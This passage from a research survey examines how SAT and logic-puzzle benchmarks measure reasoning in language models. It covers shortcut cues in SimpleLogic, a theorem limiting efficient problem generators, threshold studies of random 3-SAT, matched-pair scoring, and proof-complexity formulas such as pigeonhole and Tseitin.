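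The model was BERT, a small language model from 2018. Zhang and colleagues first set its parameters by hand so that each layer carries out one round. This version solved every problem, which showed that BERT is large enough for the task. They wanted to know whether training on examples would produce such a solution.

It isn't obvious how to draw those examples fairly. Giving every possible problem the same chance sounds neutral, but most possible problems are large. More than 99.99% of the sample would have the maximum of 30 properties and 120 rules. Zhang and colleagues therefore used two other methods, each of which can produce any SimpleLogic problem:

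- The rules-first sampler chooses how many properties, facts and rules to include, fills them in at random, and then works out the answer.
- The answers-first sampler decides which properties are true, then adds random facts and rules that agree with this.

BERT was trained on 560,000 problems from each sampler, minus a portion held out for testing. The table shows its accuracy by the number of rounds a problem needs.

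| Training sampler | Test sampler | 0 rounds | 2 rounds | 4 rounds | 6 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules-first | Rules-first | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rules-first | Answers-first | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Answers-first | Answers-first | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Answers-first | Rules-first | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |

A model that had learned the procedure would do equally well on problems from both samplers. Training on a mixture of the two brought accuracy back to 95.6% at six rounds. But when Zhang and colleagues changed the answers-first sampler slightly, so that more statements had several possible proofs, accuracy at six rounds fell to 55.2%.

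They traced part of the problem to simple cues. Adding a rule can make more statements provable but never fewer, so problems with many rules tend to have the answer "true". In the rules-first sample, the answer was "true" for 49.9% of problems with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80. More facts also make "true" more likely, while rules with more conditions make it less likely. These cues vary in strength between samplers, so a model that relies on them does badly when the sampler changes.

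To test this, Zhang and colleagues built a rules-first sample in which the number of rules no longer predicted the answer, at least up to 80 rules. At six rounds, the original model's score fell from 95.5% to 88.3% on this balanced sample. A model trained on the balanced sample scored 68.1% on answers-first problems, compared with the original model's 57.3%. The number of rules therefore explains some of the failure, but most of it remains after balancing.

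Removing several cues at once quickly becomes expensive. Suppose a share p of the problems with some combination of features has the more common answer. To keep as many of these problems as before, but with an even split, the generator has to produce k times as many, where

$$k = \frac{1}{2(1-p)}$$

Of the problems with 15 facts, 90.8% were true, which makes k more than 5. Of those whose rules also had a certain average length, 97.5% were true, which makes k 20. Of those that also had exactly 58 rules, 99.1% were true, which makes k about 56. Zhang and colleagues concluded that nobody can remove all such cues from a training set.

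SimpleLogic makes the hard RuleTaker result more difficult to interpret. BERT's accuracy fell by about 38 points at six rounds on problems that require no search, and T5's fell by about 40 points on problems that require search. Changing the sampler can apparently cause a drop this large without making the problems harder for a solver. To attribute a drop to hardness, researchers need hard and easy test problems from the same generator, ideally with the same size and format. BERT also had to answer without writing out any steps, so its failure may not carry over to models that reason at length.

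### A limit on efficient generators

A benchmark generator must supply the correct answer with every problem, which restricts the problems it can produce. *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach* (Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster, 2020) proves a theorem about this restriction for NP-hard problems, which are at least as hard as every problem in NP.

The theorem assumes that NP and coNP are different, a common assumption in complexity theory. In an NP problem, every "yes" answer has a short proof that is quick to check, such as a satisfying assignment for SAT, while in a coNP problem, every "no" answer has one. If the assumption is right, some unsatisfiable formulas have no short proof of any kind that they are unsatisfiable.

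The argument itself is brief:

1. An efficient generator uses some random bits, runs for a polynomial number of steps, and outputs an instance with its correct answer.
2. Anyone who has those bits can rerun the generator and watch it produce the same instance and answer. The bits are therefore a short proof that the answer is correct, whether it is "yes" or "no".
3. Every instance that the generator can produce has such a proof, so the task of classifying these instances is in both NP and coNP.
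4. No NP-hard problem is in coNP unless NP equals coNP. The task of classifying the generated instances is therefore not NP-hard, although the original problem is.

Therefore, no efficient generator can produce every SAT formula with its correct answer. An efficient generator can give every satisfiable formula some chance of appearing by choosing an assignment first and then adding random clauses that agree with it, but it must miss some unsatisfiable formulas.

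Yehuda and colleagues also tried a typical generation method on a database problem, deciding whether the results of one query always include those of another. They solved a small set of examples with a theorem prover, then made 99 more from each through edits that preserve the answer. A neural network trained on such data got 94.2% right on new examples made the same way. It did much worse on examples that the prover had labelled directly. One of those test sets had 537 million pairs of short queries, and always answering "no" would have scored over 90% on it.

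The theorem does not show that the generated problems are easy, because a problem can be hard without being NP-hard. For example, deciding whether a number has a factor below a given limit is in both NP and coNP, and RSA encryption relies on it being slow for large numbers. Yehuda and colleagues also constructed an artificial NP-hard problem for which the first bit of nearly every generated instance reveals the answer. They suspect that milder versions of this are common but did not prove it.

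The theorem also does not restrict benchmarks whose instances are small enough for a solver to label. A solver can take exponential time, so a generator that relies on one does not count as efficient. But a formula with 12 variables has only 4,096 assignments, and a solver checks it almost instantly. Richardson and Sabharwal and Madusanka and colleagues both labelled their problems with solvers. The theorem does not explain the SimpleLogic cues either, because SimpleLogic is not NP-hard.

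If the task is only to find a solution, the generator needs no unsatisfiable formulas, so choosing the solution in advance avoids the restriction. But random formulas built around a hidden solution tend to be easy, which is the problem Achlioptas and colleagues described. The theorem therefore doesn't establish whether a particular benchmark is hard, and finding out requires measuring its instances.

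### What current generators vary

Designers of recent generators have mostly had goals other than controlling difficulty. *SAT-RL* (2026), in its overview of logic benchmarks, emphasizes covering more kinds of puzzle and preventing memorized answers by generating puzzles automatically or replacing them regularly. A model can't have memorized a new puzzle, but the puzzle can still be easy.

Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *BeyondBench*, generate new problems for 44 tasks and sort the tasks into three suites by computational complexity. They describe the ten tasks in the hard suite as NP-complete. One of them asks for the order of multiplying a chain of matrices that needs the fewest scalar multiplications. A well-known fast method solves this task, and they use it to check answers.

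BeyondBench's SAT problems have 3 to 8 variables and 5 to 20 clauses, so each has at most 256 possible assignments. We can apply Franco and Paull's check by calculating how well random guessing would do. If each clause has three literals, a random assignment satisfies every clause about 51% of the time with 5 clauses and about 7% of the time with 20. The generator discards problems that have no solution.

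The main results are broken down by suite, task and size, but not by solver effort. GPT-5 scored 71.7% on the hard suite, with some use of tools. Size was an unreliable guide to difficulty. In puzzles where letters stand for digits, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS was often more accurate when the words were longer, with accuracy in one case rising from 78.0% to 90.4%.

Srivastava and colleagues also shrink or drop problems whose solutions would not fit within a model's output limit. This avoids penalizing a model for running out of space, but models with different limits can then be tested on different mixes of problems, which makes their average scores harder to compare.

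*SATBench* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o to turn SAT formulas into stories, for example about which musicians play jazz or rock. Its 2,100 puzzles are labeled easy, medium or hard by their number of clauses, and the hard ones have 31 to 50 clauses. Wei and colleagues do not report solver effort.

The published averages suggest that instance hardness is low. The formulas average 35.8 variables and 20.6 clauses, or about 0.6 clauses per variable. Random 3-SAT formulas this sparse are almost always satisfiable and need no backtracking, yet half of the puzzles are unsatisfiable. In the unsatisfiable ones, the contradiction probably lies in a small group of clauses. The paper's worked example has four clauses, and propagation alone refutes it.

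Accuracy still fell as the number of clauses grew. OpenAI's o4-mini, the best of the early-2025 models that Wei and colleagues tested, scored 97.6% on easy puzzles and 78.0% on hard ones. But these figures are verdict accuracy, the share of puzzles for which the model correctly said whether a solution exists, and a model can raise it by favouring one answer. GPT-4o got 81.1% of the hard satisfiable puzzles right and 18.9% of the hard unsatisfiable ones. A program that ignored the puzzle and answered "satisfiable" 81.1% of the time would be expected to get the same scores.

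Wei and colleagues suggest that unsatisfiable puzzles are harder because a model may have to rule out every assignment. But DeepSeek's R1 did better on hard unsatisfiable puzzles (83.6%) than on hard satisfiable ones (71.4%). Models also often reached correct verdicts without adequate reasoning to support them. On satisfiable puzzles, o4-mini gave the right verdict 95.0% of the time, but its reasoning passed a check by GPT-4o only 73.2% of the time.

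Benchmarks for neural networks that read formulas directly do more to control hardness. *Tiny Recursive Message Passing* (2026) describes one of them, G4SATBench, which has 3-SAT formulas at the threshold with 10 to 300 variables. The benchmark also uses a second kind of generator, which adds clauses until the formula becomes unsatisfiable, then flips one literal in the last clause to make a satisfiable twin. According to *Neural Approaches to SAT Solving* (2025), the threshold formulas are meant to be difficult, while the twins are meant to keep a network from relying on superficial features.

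*SATQuest* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) adapts the twin method for language models. Its test set has 140 pairs of formulas with 3 to 16 variables and four clauses per variable. On the yes-or-no question, a model gets credit only if it is right about both formulas in a pair, so random guessing succeeds a quarter of the time. A method that only counts variables and clauses always fails because it gives both twins the same answer.

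Of these three benchmarks, SATQuest documents hardness best. Zhao and colleagues publish solver guesses, conflicts and propagations for each instance and plot accuracy against the number of guesses. Accuracy tends to fall as guesses increase, but the formulas also get longer. For some tasks the answer is a string with one digit per clause, up to 64 digits, so a model could fail more often just because it has more to read and write. Comparing formulas of equal size with different solver counts would help separate the effect of hardness from that of length.

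SATQuest also presents each formula in four formats, including mathematical notation, a story about cookies, and DIMACS, the compact number format that solvers read. OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest overall accuracy, 56%, and did about equally well in all four formats. R1 and another reasoning model, QwQ-32B, did best with mathematical notation. When they had to find a solution, their accuracy was 9% and 10% lower with DIMACS, even though the formulas and therefore the solver counts were the same.

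## Language models on random 3-SAT around the threshold

In random 3-SAT, the work a solver must do depends on clause density and peaks near the satisfiability threshold. This makes it a natural test of whether language models fail on the formulas that take solvers the most work. Two groups have run the test, and their results look contradictory. In one study, accuracy fell near the threshold and partly recovered at higher densities, the reverse of the pattern in solver effort. In the other, most models scored close to 100% at low densities and close to 0% at high ones, where solvers need less work again, with no distinct change at the threshold.

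### Small formulas, with a solution required

For *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025) generated 60,000 formulas with 3 to 10 variables and up to 11 clauses per variable, then tested models on a random sample of about 5,000. The average formula had 7.2 variables and 33 clauses. In the menu version, each variable is a dish and each clause is a guest. A guest who likes nachos and ratatouille but dislikes pie is happy if the order includes nachos, includes ratatouille or leaves out pie, so this guest represents the clause (nachos ∨ ratatouille ∨ ¬pie). In the other version, the model gets the raw clauses as lists of numbers.

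In the main task, search, the model had to give an assignment that satisfies every clause or say that none exists. In a separate decision task, it had to say only whether the formula is satisfiable.

The main test covered five models from 2024 and early 2025: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and DeepSeek R1. On the search task, accuracy fell to about 10% for every model except R1 in what Hazra and colleagues call the hard region, the range of densities where some formulas are satisfiable and others are not. R1 also did worse there, but it was still more accurate than the other models were in the easy regions. R1 had this advantage with a much larger token budget, up to 32,000 tokens (pieces of words) for reasoning alone, while the others had 8,000 to 16,000 for their whole answer. However, the other models' answers stayed about the same length regardless of the problem's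 length.

The recovery at high densities depends on the models or the prompt. In *Can Large Language Models Reason?*, an earlier version of the work, Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 Turbo and five other models. GPT-4 improved again past the hard region, but the others stayed low. The 2025 prompt places more emphasis on returning an empty answer when no solution exists, and includes an instruction to check carefully before finishing. The newer models may have been better at recognizing unsatisfiable formulas, or the firmer instruction may have made them more likely to answer that a formula has no solution.

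When GPT-4 Turbo only had to translate each menu into a formula and pass it to the solver MiniSat, accuracy was close to 100% at every density, so the models' failures came from solving the problems unaided, not from reading the menus. Adding three worked examples to the prompt did not help in the hard region.

Hazra and colleagues also read R1's written reasoning and compared it with known search methods. R1 set a variable, propagated the consequences, detected contradictions and went back to an earlier choice, while GPT-4o picked values one after another and never backtracked. Most of R1's mistakes were bookkeeping errors, such as leaving out one of 48 clauses or continuing to use a value it had already withdrawn. It also tended to stop before covering every branch, and then classified a satisfiable formula as unsatisfiable.

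R1's outputs grew longer as the density rose and stayed long at high densities, where a solver's work decreases. They stayed long because R1 tried several approaches before answering that a formula had no solution.

### How far lucky guessing goes

A model could do worse near the threshold just because solutions become rare. Hazra and colleagues counted each formula's solutions to compute its solution density, the share of all assignments that satisfy it. On satisfiable formulas, every model except R1 was more accurate when solution density was higher, in both the easy and hard regions.

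Each random clause rules out one-eighth of the assignments, so the average solution density of a formula with n variables and clause density α is

$$\left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^{\alpha n}$$

With 10 variables, about 71 of the 1,024 possible assignments (6.9%) are solutions at α = 2, and three or four (0.3%) at the threshold, α = 4.267.

A program could try, say, 30 random assignments, return the first one that works, and otherwise answer that there is no solution. On a 10-variable formula with the average solution density, it would find a solution 88% of the time at α = 2 and 10% of the time at the threshold. At α = 8 it would almost never find one, but at least 97% of the formulas are unsatisfiable, so its answer would nearly always be right. Its accuracy would follow an easy-hard-easy curve without any reasoning. Requiring a solution rules out a program that only counts clauses, but not this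 one, so a dip near the threshold is still weak evidence that models fail because the formulas are hard for solvers.

Solution density is partly related to solver hardness, since scarce solutions help make a backtracking search slow. But even at the threshold, Crawford and Auton's solver needed very little search with 25 variables, and the formulas here have at most 10. One or two extra guesses by a solver seem unlikely to explain a fall to 10%.

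The threshold itself is also in a different place for such small formulas. With three variables there are only eight possible clauses, and a formula is unsatisfiable only if all eight appear. When clauses are drawn at random with repeats, as in this study, that has an even chance of happening after 19 or 20 draws, or about 6.5 clauses per variable. For larger formulas, *On the Expressive Power of GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability* (2026) quotes a formula fitted by Crawford and Auton for the number of clauses at which half of the formulas are satisfiable:

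$$4.258\,n + 58.26\,n^{-2/3}$$

For 10 variables this gives 5.5 clauses per variable. The true value is probably somewhat lower, because at 20 variables the formula gives 4.65 while Crawford and Auton measured about 4.55. Either way, most 10-variable formulas with a density of 4.267 still have solutions, but only a few each, so the 30-guess program does badly on them. At the true crossover for 10 variables, half of the formulas are unsatisfiable, so the program would score above 50% again.

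Hazra and colleagues could separate the two explanations with formulas they already have. The average solution density depends only on the number of clauses. Formulas with 5 variables and 21 clauses are close to the usual threshold, and formulas with 10 variables and 20 clauses are far below it, but both kinds have an average solution density of 6% to 7% and are about the same length. If models do equally well on both, clause density has no effect of its own.

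R1's results are the study's best evidence for something other than luck. Its accuracy on satisfiable formulas was about the same whether they had many solutions or few, so a scarcity of solutions does not explain why it did worse in the hard region. The remaining explanations are the amount of search required and the number of clauses to track, and an average over clause density cannot separate them.

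### Easier versions of SAT

The same study includes two kinds of formulas that a fast method always solves. In 2-SAT, where the threshold is at one clause per variable, most models again had a dip in accuracy around that density, which Hazra and colleagues interpret as sensitivity to structural hardness. But 2-SAT formulas at the threshold are still easy for a solver. A simpler explanation is solution density, the share of assignments that satisfy the formula. Each two-literal clause rules out a quarter of the assignments, so with 10 variables the average solution density drops from 5.6% at one clause per variable to 0.3% at two. The evidence for the dip is also limited because the tested densities start at the theoretical threshold of 1, so there are no results below it.

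In Horn-SAT, each clause has at most one unnegated literal. Such clauses include rules of the form "if A and B then C", as in SimpleLogic. Propagation alone solves every Horn formula. Random Horn formulas also have a satisfiability threshold, but the models' accuracy showed no clear pattern around it.

R1 got nearly everything right on both problems, with no drop near the threshold. It clearly beat the score of about 84% that a program would have got by always answering "no solution", since only about 16% of the formulas in each full set were satisfiable. R1 therefore handled formulas that need little or no backtracking, and had trouble only with 3-SAT.

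### Larger formulas, with only a verdict required

*Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2026), by a different group from the one behind SimpleLogic, tested 12 models on much larger formulas. The models included several versions of Claude, two DeepSeek models, and OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 to o1 and GPT-5. The test set had 320 formulas at each of five densities: 3.5, 4.0, 4.5, 5.0 and 5.5. Each formula had 75 variables. The prompt asked for a solution if one existed, but accuracy measures only whether the model correctly answered "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable".

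Most models were right nearly every time at a density of 3.5 and wrong nearly every time at 5.0 and above. They answered "satisfiable" almost regardless of the formula, while the correct answer changed from mostly "satisfiable" to mostly "unsatisfiable" as density rose. A program that always answers "satisfiable" would score exactly the percentage of formulas that are satisfiable. At a density of 5.5, the expected number of solutions per formula is about 0.05, so at most about 5% of formulas are satisfiable, and the program would score no higher than that.

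Zhang and colleagues confirmed with MiniSat that a solver's work on 75-variable formulas peaks near the threshold. Most models' accuracy was therefore lowest where the solver's work was already falling, with no separate dip where that work peaked.

GPT-5 came closest to the correct pattern. It answered "satisfiable" less often as the density rose, but the change was more gradual than in the true labels and came at higher densities. OpenAI's o1 leaned towards "unsatisfiable", giving that answer more often than the other models did, which lowered its accuracy at a density of 3.5. DeepSeek's reasoning model and GPT-3.5 also avoided the strong bias towards "satisfiable". However, GPT-3.5's results show that less one-sided answers can come from guessing, because in a later test on unsatisfiable formulas it failed almost completely as the formulas grew.

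The prompt also asked the models how many guesses they had made and how many conflicts they had encountered. In most cases the reported numbers did not rise near the threshold. Claude 3.5 Haiku reported a clear increase, but its verdicts did not follow the correct pattern. Zhang and colleagues concluded that these numbers do not measure any search the models carried out, and excluded them from further analysis.

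### Matched pairs

Zhang and colleagues built pairs of nearly identical formulas, one satisfiable and one not, to stop a biased model from scoring well. These pairs resemble the twins in SATQuest, but the formulas are larger. They started with unsatisfiable formulas of 5 to 140 variables and densities from 3.5 to 4.0. They tried up to three small edits on each: reversing the sign of a literal, replacing a variable or deleting a clause. They stopped as soon as MiniSat found the edited formula satisfiable. The two formulas in a pair have almost the same density and length.

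Pairs like this are demanding. If changing one clause makes an unsatisfiable formula satisfiable, any solution to the new formula satisfies all the unchanged clauses, so it must violate the original version of the changed clause, because the original formula has no solution. Removing that one clause would therefore make the original formula satisfiable. A model that overlooks it, as R1 did when it considered 47 clauses out of 48, can find an apparent solution and give the wrong verdict. Formulas with 25 variables have about 90 to 100 clauses at these densities, and any one of them could be decisive.

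The score for the pairs is the Accurate Differentiation Rate (ADR), the share of pairs for which the model gives the right verdict on both formulas. For M pairs, let A_i be 1 if the model is right about the satisfiable formula in pair i and 0 otherwise, and let B_i be the same for the unsatisfiable one. Then

$$\text{ADR} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} A_i B_i$$

If r_S and r_U are the model's accuracies on the satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas, the ADR lies within these bounds:

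$$\max(0,\; r_S + r_U - 1) \;\le\; \text{ADR} \;\le\; \min(r_S, r_U) \;\le\; \frac{r_S + r_U}{2}$$

The last term is ordinary accuracy, so the ADR can never exceed it. The upper bound holds because a pair counts only if the model is right about both formulas. The ADR is lowest when the model's errors on the two kinds of formulas fall in different pairs, because each error then disqualifies a different pair.

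A model that always answers "satisfiable" has r_S = 1 and r_U = 0, so its accuracy is 0.5 and its ADR is 0. A model that correctly classifies every satisfiable formula and 60% of the unsatisfiable ones has an accuracy of 0.8 and an ADR of 0.6.

A program that answers "satisfiable" at random with probability q has an expected ADR of q(1−q). Chance performance therefore ranges from 0, when the program always gives the same answer, to 0.25, when it gives each answer half the time. Most models without special training for reasoning scored close to 1 on the smallest formulas but below 0.2 on those with 25 or more variables. These low scores are within the range of chance, so they are no evidence that the models could tell satisfiable formulas from unsatisfiable ones at those sizes.

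GPT-5 scored 0.79 with 25 variables, so it was right about at least 79% of each kind of formula. It scored 0.35 with 50 variables, but only about 20% of those runs finished before the time limit. The score must leave out the unfinished runs, because otherwise it could not exceed 0.20. If GPT-5 received the usual 70 pairs, it can have finished both runs for at most 14 of them, and 0.35 of 14 is about 5 correct pairs. Random guessing would get 3 or 4 of 14 right. The formulas that GPT-5 finished in time may also have been easier than the rest. The 0.35 is therefore weak evidence of how accurate GPT-5 is at this size. The timeouts are better evidence that the formulas were too hard for it, at least within the time allowed.

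An ADR well below accuracy does not necessarily reveal a new weakness. Zhang and colleagues also built pairs from graph-colouring problems with 30 nodes, on which GPT-5 had an accuracy of 0.77 and an ADR of 0.60. They take the gap as a sign that ordinary scores overstate reasoning ability, but the stricter scoring alone could produce it. GPT-5 correctly classified 76% of the colourable graphs and, judging from the other published figures, about 79% of the rest. If its errors were unrelated, it would get both graphs right in 0.76 × 0.79 = 0.60 of the pairs. ADR is most useful for exposing one-sided answers, and reporting r_S and r_U separately would also expose them.

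### Unsatisfiable formulas from the satisfiable side

The unsatisfiable formulas in these pairs are unusual, because nearly all large random formulas at densities between 3.5 and 4.0 have solutions. Unsatisfiable formulas in this range become rarer as size increases. Zhang and colleagues generated formulas at these densities and discarded the satisfiable ones until they had 70 unsatisfiable formulas of each size.

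In theory, a random 3-SAT formula with 100 variables and 350 clauses is almost always satisfiable, but every formula in this set is unsatisfiable. A model that answers "satisfiable" here has failed to find the contradiction, even though that answer would be a good default for ordinary formulas of that density.

The formulas may also be easier or harder to refute than typical unsatisfiable ones. With fewer clauses than usual, a contradiction has to come from a part of the formula that happens to be tightly constrained. A solver may find it quickly if that part is small. If the contradiction involves many clauses, the solver may take longer than usual, because few clauses are available to rule out a wrong guess. The decline in accuracy with size was measured on these rare formulas, so it may not hold for the unsatisfiable formulas that the generator usually produces above the threshold.

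Zhang and colleagues also converted the pairs into other problems. In vertex cover, the task is to choose at most k nodes of a network so that every link touches at least one of them. A standard conversion produces a network where this is possible exactly when the formula is satisfiable. The models gave the same answer to the formula and the network 75.3% of the time. That rate alone doesn't show consistent reasoning, because a model that answered "yes" to everything would score 100%. With 25 variables, GPT-5's ADR fell from 0.79 on the formulas to about 0.27 on the networks, close to the score for random guessing. The conversion keeps the logical content but makes the problem much longer. In the textbook version, a formula with 25 variables and 94 clauses becomes a network of 332 nodes.

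The 2-SAT pairs again distinguish the effect of problem type from that of size. GPT-5 kept a high ADR up to 50 variables, the largest size tested, while Claude Opus 4 failed almost entirely beyond 10 variables because it kept answering "satisfiable". As with the models Hazra and colleagues tested, a model could still do poorly on 2-SAT even though an efficient method for solving it exists.

### Why the two accuracy curves differ

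The two main experiments differ in nearly every important respect.

| | Hazra and colleagues (2025) | Zhang and colleagues, main test |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | 3 to 10 | 75 |
| Clauses | up to 110 | about 260 to 410 |
| Clause density | about 1 to 11 | 3.5 to 5.5 |
| Correct answer for a satisfiable formula | a valid solution | the word "satisfiable" |
| Average solution density at the threshold | 0.3% with 10 variables | about 3 in 10¹⁹ |

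The choice of scoring matters most at low densities, where almost all formulas are satisfiable. A model that outputs "satisfiable" without finding a solution is marked correct on the verdict but fails the search task. If a model is biased towards "satisfiable", its search score falls as solutions become rarer, while its verdict score stays near 100% until unsatisfiable formulas become common. The bias therefore hides any difficulty the model has before the threshold when only verdicts are scored.

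At high densities, a model's accuracy depends on what it answers when it can't solve the formula. Hazra and colleagues found that some models did not work through longer formulas. In one example, the model's output described solving the formula by hand as impractical, recommended using a solver, and gave an empty answer. Their test counts an empty answer as "no solution", which is nearly always correct at high densities. They suspect that models had learned to associate long problems with unsatisfiability. In the 75-variable test, most models instead defaulted to "satisfiable", which is nearly always wrong at high densities.

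How much these defaults raise accuracy depends on the balance of labels. In Hazra and colleagues' full set, about two-thirds of the 3-SAT formulas are satisfiable, but the share changes with density, as it does for the larger formulas. A model that defaults to the more common answer would therefore get a higher overall accuracy. Plotting accuracy by density does not fix the problem, because most formulas in each density group have the same answer, except near the crossover.

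Formula size also affects what the models can do. With 10 variables, a model can find a solution at low densities with a few good guesses, and a contradiction among 80 or more clauses can be fairly obvious. With 75 variables, random guessing will almost certainly fail even at a density of 3.5. The models Zhang and colleagues tested were often accurate on formulas with 5 or 10 variables, so their results on small formulas are closer to those of Hazra and colleagues than the main experiment suggests. Zhang and colleagues also tested densities only up to 5.5, so their data would not show a recovery in accuracy at 8 or 10 clauses per variable.

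The two groups partly agree on verdicts. Hazra and colleagues found that every model except R1 often called unsatisfiable formulas satisfiable in the decision version of the menu task, even when the formulas had at most 10 variables. The studies disagree mainly about the shape of the accuracy curve, and either shape can arise even if accuracy is not sensitive to solver effort.

### Evidence from newer models

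The bias towards "satisfiable" persists in some newer tests. *The Tell-Tale Trace* (2026) reports that Llama3-70B was correct on 52.6% of satisfiable formulas but only 15.9% of unsatisfiable ones, for which it wrongly claimed a solution in 80% of its answers. On these unsatisfiable formulas, the model searched relatively little for contradictions and did a lot of checking of individual assignments. Checking assignments individually is a poor way to establish that no solution exists, because each check rules out only one assignment.

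Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*, compared verdicts with solutions for seven openly available models. They used 2-SAT formulas with a deliberately simple structure, written out in English. Llama-3.3-70B answered "satisfiable" for 88.3% of the unsatisfiable formulas. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was less one-sided, but its verdict accuracy on unsatisfiable formulas fell from 91.7% with 5 clauses to 40.0% with 100.

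The gap between correct verdicts and valid solutions was largest for a family of satisfiable formulas in which a few variables can take any value and each of the others must equal one of these or its opposite. A solver never reaches a contradiction on such a formula, because no choice rules out a solution and propagation sets the remaining variables. With 50 clauses, GPT-OSS-120B's verdict was correct 100% of the time, but it produced a valid solution only 8.3% of the time. For Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B, the figures were 98.3% and 8.3%.

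| Clauses | Average solution density | GPT-OSS-120B, valid solutions | Qwen3-Next-80B, valid solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3% | 83.3% | 91.7% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 50.0% | 63.3% |
| 50 | 0.000003% | 8.3% | 8.3% |

Valid solutions became less common as the formulas grew, although the solver still didn't need to search. Each variable that isn't free halves the share of assignments that work, so we can calculate that share. Guessing alone can't explain the results, since a random assignment would almost never satisfy a 50-clause formula and the models occasionally did. The table shows that accuracy can fall steeply without any increase in solver conflicts. Each number comes from only 10 formulas, each written in six ways.

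*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tests six models, including the more recent commercial models GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine kinds of puzzles, one of which is SAT. A program accepts a SAT answer only if it assigns a value to every variable in the clauses and satisfies them all, so a model gets no credit for just answering "satisfiable". Across the puzzles, accuracy was high on simple instances and then fell abruptly, often by more than 50%.

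Utsho and colleagues argue that a model with a genuine method would get worse gradually, and that an abrupt collapse indicates reliance on superficial patterns. The formulas they tested weaken this argument, because small errors add up over many clauses, as they do over the cells of a large grid puzzle. If a model handles each clause correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, the same method gets every clause right in 90% of problems with 10 clauses but only 37% of those with 100.

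These studies did not test any of the strongest models available at the end of 2026, so the sizes at which their models failed are not a limit for current ones. The measurement problems apply to any model, however. Varying only the clause density also changes the number of solutions, the length of the problem and the most likely answer. Verma came closer to isolating solver effort by comparing formulas with nearly the same density but very different numbers of conflicts.

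## Formulas that are hard for solvers but not for language models

In random 3-SAT, clause density and solver effort change together, so either could explain why models fail near the threshold. Separating the two requires formulas that look alike but require very different amounts of work from a solver. Such formulas come from proof complexity, the study of how long proofs have to be. They are all unsatisfiable, because a satisfiable formula always has a short proof, namely a solution.

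### Resolution

Clause-learning solvers in effect search for proofs in a system called resolution, which has a single rule. From (B∨x) and (C∨¬x), where B and C stand for any literals joined by "or", it allows the conclusion (B∨C). If x is false, B must hold, and if x is true, C must. To prove a formula unsatisfiable, one applies the rule until it produces the empty clause, which no assignment satisfies. For (x∨y)(x∨¬y)(¬x∨y)(¬x∨¬y), a formula on which a solver meets two conflicts, the proof has three steps:

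1. (x∨y) and (x∨¬y) give (x).
2. (¬x∨y) and (¬x∨¬y) give (¬x).
3. (x) and (¬x) give the empty clause.

The length of a proof is the number of clauses in it, which here is seven, including the original four.

*Proof Complexity and SAT Solving* (Buss and Nordström, 2019) explains how proof length limits solvers. Each clause that a solver learns from a conflict follows from earlier clauses by a chain of resolution steps, so a finished run on an unsatisfiable formula contains a resolution proof. If every resolution proof of a formula is long, even perfect guesses can't make the run short. When a short proof exists, a solver that always guessed well and kept every learned clause could stay within a polynomial factor of its length, but no algorithm can reliably find such proofs quickly unless P = NP, meaning that every NP problem can be solved quickly.

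### Pigeonhole and parity formulas

A pigeonhole formula encodes the claim that n+1 pigeons fit into n holes without sharing. It has a variable for each pair of a pigeon and a hole, a clause requiring each pigeon to have a hole, and, for each hole and each pair of pigeons, a clause that prevents the two pigeons from sharing the hole. With four pigeons and three holes, the formula has 12 variables and 22 clauses. A person refutes it by counting, but a resolution proof can't express a count directly. Haken proved in 1985 that the shortest resolution proof grows exponentially with n. *Further simulations between tropical and linear programming* (2026) shows that the proofs need only polynomial size in a system whose lines can express that at least a given number of literals are true.

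Tseitin formulas do the same with parity, the property of being odd or even. They start from a graph, a set of vertices joined by edges. Each edge is a variable and each vertex has a label, 0 or 1. The formula requires an odd number of true edges at every vertex labelled 1 and an even number at every vertex labelled 0. For a triangle with edges x, y and z and labels 1, 0 and 0, the clauses are:

- (x∨z)(¬x∨¬z), so x and z differ
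- (x∨¬y)(¬x∨y), so x and y are equal
- (y∨¬z)(¬y∨z), so y and z are equal

These can't all hold. The same contradiction arises in any graph whose labels add up to an odd number. Summing the number of true edges at each vertex counts every true edge twice, so the total must be even.

The minimum length of a resolution proof depends on the graph. If we add up the constraints for a group of vertices, the edges inside the group cancel, which leaves a parity statement about the edges going out of the group. Writing a parity statement about k edges takes 2^(k−1) clauses. A ladder graph has two long rails joined by rungs, and we can build a proof along it from one end. Only two edges connect the finished part to the rest, so two clauses are enough to carry the result forward. In an expander, every group of up to half the vertices has many edges going out of it. With 20 such edges, the statement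 takes 524,288 clauses. Urquhart proved in 1987 that every resolution proof for these formulas on expanders is exponentially long. A random graph with three edges at every vertex is almost always an expander.

These formulas are hard for resolution but not for every solver. *Algebraic Diversity of Switching Functions* (2026) describes a method that groups clauses with the same variables, finds the parity equation each group encodes, and solves the equations by elimination. According to *Extending CDCL to disjunctions of parity equations* (2026), the solver CryptoMiniSat handles Tseitin formulas efficiently because it detects such equations. A language model that recognized the graph could do even less work, since it would only have to check whether the labels have an odd sum.

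### The case for proof length

In *Beyond Clause Count*, Jiang and Cai (2026) propose proof complexity as an explanation for why language models fail on unsatisfiable formulas. They gave models the clauses directly, without a story. Their main test compared Tseitin formulas from different kinds of graph, controlling for the number of clauses, and used implication chains and random 3-clause formulas as controls. Some Tseitin families were much harder for the models than others with the same number of clauses. Clause count therefore does not explain the failures. A natural candidate is graph structure, which determines proof length.

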